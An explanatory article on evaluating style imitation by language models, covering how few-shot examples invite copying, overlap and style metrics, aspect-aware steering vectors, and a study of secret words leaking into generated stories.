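Most people who want a particular style paste a few samples into the prompt and ask for more of the same, rather than building a steering vector. Because the samples are in the context, the model can copy from them, and it is easy to mistake the copying for imitation. An author's sentences are already in that author's style, so an output that reuses them will do well on any test that measures only style.

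### Checking style, wording and meaning together

Suppose a user gives a model the ferry notice as an example and asks it to rewrite this message in the same style:

> Hi everyone! We're closing the library at six, so if you've got any late books, please pop by the desk and pay.

The table shows four possible outputs. The overlap figures are real calculations, and the other two columns are my own judgement.

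| Output | Style match | Overlap with the notice | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message, unchanged | Low | 0.12 | All |
| The ferry notice, unchanged | Perfect | 1.00 | None |
| The library leaves at six. Readers with late books board first. | High | 0.55 | Some |
| The library closes at six. Readers with late books pay at the desk. | High | 0.25 | All |

*Target overlap* is the share of wording that an output has in common with the example it should imitate. The figures here use ROUGE-L, a common measure:

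overlap = 2 × S / (words in the output + words in the example)

S is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The last output shares "The", "at" and "with" with the notice, so its overlap is 2 × 3 / (13 + 11), or 0.25. Nearly any two English texts share a few words like these, so even a good imitation won't score zero.

Tests of style and meaning can miss the copying in the third output. It has the notice's rhythm and keeps the library, the hour and the late books, so it could get respectable scores on both. The overlap of 0.55 reveals the copying, because the model has also taken "leaves" and "board first" from the notice.

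Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, measure overlap for this reason, and they use the first two rows of the table as baselines. One of their style measures relies on a program called LUAR, which has learned to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. If E is the vector for a text, the score is:

style match = (1 + cos(E(output), E(example))) / 2

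A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means that they are perpendicular.

If the user wants a new text instead of a rewrite, the output has no source text whose meaning it must keep. Measuring the output's overlap with the examples is then the main way to avoid counting a copy as a successful imitation.

### How much do examples help?

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well models imitate the writing of about 400 ordinary people, generating over 40,000 outputs per model. Each prompt contained a summary of a real text and five other samples by its author, and the model had to write the text in that author's style. One classifier then judged whether the output and the original had the same author. A second picked the output's five most likely authors from a pool of 50 to 150. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates, in percent,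 with and without the samples.

| Kind of writing | Same author, no examples | Same author, five examples | In top five, no examples | In top five, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.1 | 95.3 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| Email | 85.0 | 96.2 | 28.6 | 59.7 |
| Forums | 56.7 | 63.7 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| Blogs | 8.2 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 39.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate people better in news and email than in forums and blogs. The scores fit that, but the news scores are weak evidence of imitation. GPT-4o did almost as well on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing, probably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Examples made the clearest difference in email, where they doubled the top-five score. Whether forums or blogs are harder to imitate depends on the classifier.

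Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text lowered them. For email, averaged over three models, the same-author score fell from 95% to 81% and the top-five score from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples shows too little of how a person's writing varies.

They didn't measure overlap with the samples, so some of the improvement from examples could have come from reused phrases. Gupta and Ishihara measured this overlap in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). For each of 100 people whose reviews were unusually consistent in style, they gave six models three of the person's Amazon reviews and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An output passed if its LUAR vector was as close to the examples as one would expect from the same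 author. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three models never passed.

Gemini's lead seems to have come mostly from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the examples, or nearly four per review. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three genuine reviews by each of 100 people with three others by the same person, they found only 58 exact matches in total. Near-copies were also common. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the generated review replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

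Gemini's style match was closer for authors whose examples shared more words with its output (a rank correlation of about 0.4), as we would expect if copying raised the score. The most direct test would have been to rescore Gemini's reviews with the copied sentences removed, but Gupta and Ishihara didn't do this.

The human figure of 58 also shows that the ideal overlap is above zero, because people have favourite phrases and repeat them in reviews of unrelated products. On a measure of shared three-word phrases, the other five models all repeated less of an author's wording than the author did. An output with hardly any overlap may therefore have missed part of the style.

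### Steering away from reversed examples

Tran and colleagues had the same problem with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They gave each model sixteen posts by one Reddit user and asked it to rewrite another user's post in that style. With a simple prompt, Llama's outputs were on average 23 times as long as the post it had to rewrite. This length and the high overlap suggest that Llama was mostly copying the examples.

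In the table, style match is the LUAR score, overlap is ROUGE-L against the examples, and meaning is a similarity score between the output and the original post.

| Method | Llama, style | Llama, overlap | Llama, meaning | Qwen, style | Qwen, overlap | Qwen, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.849 | 0.591 | 0.293 | 0.770 | 0.411 | 0.607 |
| Describe the style, then rewrite | 0.636 | 0.092 | 0.541 | 0.651 | 0.084 | 0.699 |
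| Steer along one direction | 0.626 | 0.065 | 0.712 | 0.660 | 0.045 | 0.770 |
| Aspect-aware steering | 0.656 | 0.039 | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.044 | 0.821 |

The simple prompt does best on style, but it also produces by far the most copying and nearly always the worst score for meaning.

*Aspect-aware steering* is Tran and colleagues' own method. It builds on difference-of-means steering, but makes its own contrasting texts:

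1. Ask the model to rewrite the examples with one aspect of their style reversed and the meaning unchanged. Do this four times for each of four aspects: tone, figurative language, perspective and structure.
2. For each aspect, subtract the average activations on the rewrites from the activations on the examples.
3. Merge the four differences into one vector, giving more weight to numbers that are large and to aspects whose direction agrees with the others.
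4. Add the vector to the activations while the model rewrites the new post. For each post, search for the greatest strength that doesn't make the text break down.

Reversing the tone of the ferry notice might give "Hop aboard! We're off from Oban at nine, and our lovely cyclists get first dibs." Both versions mention Oban, nine o'clock and bicycles, so most of the content should cancel out.

A simpler reason for the low overlap is also that the model has no example posts in its context to copy from. The token counts imply that the prompts in step 4 averaged about 66 tokens, too few to hold the sixteen posts, so any wording the model reuses from them has to come through the vector.

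The overlap scores exaggerate the difference between the methods, though. An output the length of one post could copy an example post in full and still score only about 0.12, because the other fifteen posts count towards the length of the example text. A score of 0.044 is much less impressive when the maximum is 0.12 rather than 1. The scores for pairs of adjacent words are better evidence. A full copy would also score about 0.12 on that measure, and aspect-aware steering in Qwen scored 0.005.

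Aspect-aware steering matches style slightly better than the other methods that avoid copying, as measured by LUAR. The improvement is larger on a second measure, StyleCAV, where aspect-aware steering scored 0.676 in Llama and steering along one direction scored 0.552.

The aspects of style are also harder to separate than the description suggests. GPT-4.1 judged that the intended aspect changed most in 94% of the tone rewrites, but in only 26% of the structure rewrites. In a development test that scored style from −1 to 1, a single direction taken from neutral rewrites scored 0.055, figurative language alone scored 0.463, and all four aspects together scored 0.485. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for the opposite style instead of a neutral one, and only a little from combining aspects.

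Stronger steering loses more of the meaning, as with other style vectors. In the same development test, raising a fixed strength from 0.3 to 0.5 improved the style score from 0.170 to 0.409 but lowered the meaning score from 0.910 to 0.761. At 0.9, the meaning score fell to 0.296, and the style score fell as well. Searching for a separate strength for each post gave scores of 0.480 for style and 0.694 for meaning.

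Tran and colleagues also asked people to compare their method, aspect-aware steering, running on Qwen, with TinyStyler, a small model trained specifically for style transfer. In 210 judgements on 70 Reddit posts, people preferred aspect-aware steering 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. GPT-4.1 chose aspect-aware steering in 71% of its non-tied comparisons on Reddit posts, 81% on tweets and 94% on longer writing. The Reddit result is the most impressive because TinyStyler was trained on Reddit posts.

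Neither comparison included the simple prompt, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed or minded its copying. The published samples are also rougher than the scores suggest. One changed the description of a footballer from "practically untouchable" to "PRACtically UNTACHOOL". Another kept the claim that Rooney was for sale but omitted the manager's opinion of him, which was the point of the original.

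### Theme, a third influence

A text can also take ideas from its context without copying the wording or style. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word did not appear in any story. But when it was "violin", one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", and when it was "lighthouse", another wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

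To measure this, they showed a language model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a particular word. This was normally the same model that wrote the stories. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches under two instructions.

| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
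| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score well below 50% also means that the secret word affected the story. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme connected with the word, every model except DeepSeek avoided it so strongly that readers usually picked the other story. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety. Sonnet set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, but chose a different setting when the secret word was "lighthouse".

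A reader who knew about the instruction could reverse each answer and be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. Exploiting the avoidance is harder without reversing the answers. Telling readers to look for conspicuous absences raised their score above chance for Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%), but not for the other four models reported.

The 420 trials per model are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would be. Fifteen secret words give 105 pairs of stories, and each pair is used in four trials, so one unusually obvious story affects many of the results. With fifteen randomly chosen nouns, the effect persisted but was weaker, at 60% to 70% for the four models that had scored highest. Models could also match each other's stories to the secret words. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did. Holtzman and West haven't formally tested human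 readers.

How much the theme shows in the text depends on how many choices the task leaves open. Short jokes revealed nothing about the theme, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for eleven of the fifteen words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance. Model size matters too. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable effect, while one with 70 billion scored 84%.

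Concept induction heads might contribute to this, but Holtzman and West examined only the outputs. They suggest that a model has to attend to the secret to avoid it, and that this attention then influences close decisions about setting or character. Consistent with this, when they told Llama 4 to focus on a decoy word, matches with the real secret fell to 51%, and readers could match the decoy 71% of the time.

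A low overlap score therefore can't rule out borrowed content in style imitation. A model that sees three stories about sailing might set its own story in a harbour without reusing any phrases. A small change to the two-story test could detect this. Researchers would give a model examples by one author on different subjects, then check whether readers can tell which examples led to which output. Because the style is the same throughout, readers would have to rely on subject matter or wording to match them correctly.

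### What this means for prompts

Gupta and Ishihara tested the most obvious instruction, "do not copy", by comparing a prompt without it to a longer one that told the model not to copy any specific sentences or phrases. The table shows how many sentences exactly matched the examples.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with "do not copy" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 |
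| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 3 |

Copying nearly stopped in Grok and GPT 5.2 Pro but hardly changed in the model that copied the most. The longer prompt banned copying but also described the elements of style to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, so the drop may not be due to the ban alone. The average distance between Grok's reviews and the author's style rose from 0.447 to 0.532, while GPT 5.2 Pro's reviews moved slightly closer, so less copying doesn't have to mean a worse imitation. These tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may follow the instruction better.

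Having the model describe the style before rewriting has a larger measured effect. In Tran and colleagues' tests, it reduced Llama's overlap from 0.591 to 0.092. Another version asked about tone, syntax and other aspects in turn and kept the examples in the conversation throughout. Its overlap was 0.111, so asking for an analysis first seems to prevent most of the copying even when the examples stay in the conversation. Both results come from models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and both methods made the outputs more than ten times as long as the original post.

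Banning a theme can backfire, as the secret-word stories show. If a user doesn't want a story about boats, naming another subject is probably safer than listing everything connected with boats. The decoy results support this, though they come from single words in short stories. Leaving the unwanted material out of the prompt is safer still. Telling the models not to reveal the word did help, but not enough. Without that instruction, readers matched the word to the story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models tested.

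Other common recommendations offer advice but no evidence about copying. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that are relevant but varied enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. Anthropic's *best practices for prompt engineering* warns that newer models are very sensitive to the details of examples. Google's *Include few-shot examples* cautions that a model may overfit its response to the examples if the prompt contains too many.

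All of this is plausible, and Wang and colleagues' results partly support the advice about variety, since samples on a single subject made the imitation worse. But they measured resemblance to the author, not copying, so their finding that ten samples work about as well as two doesn't show whether ten lead to more copying or less. Using examples on a different subject from the new text isn't enough to prevent copying. Gupta and Ishihara did this for every review, and Gemini still copied hundreds of sentences.
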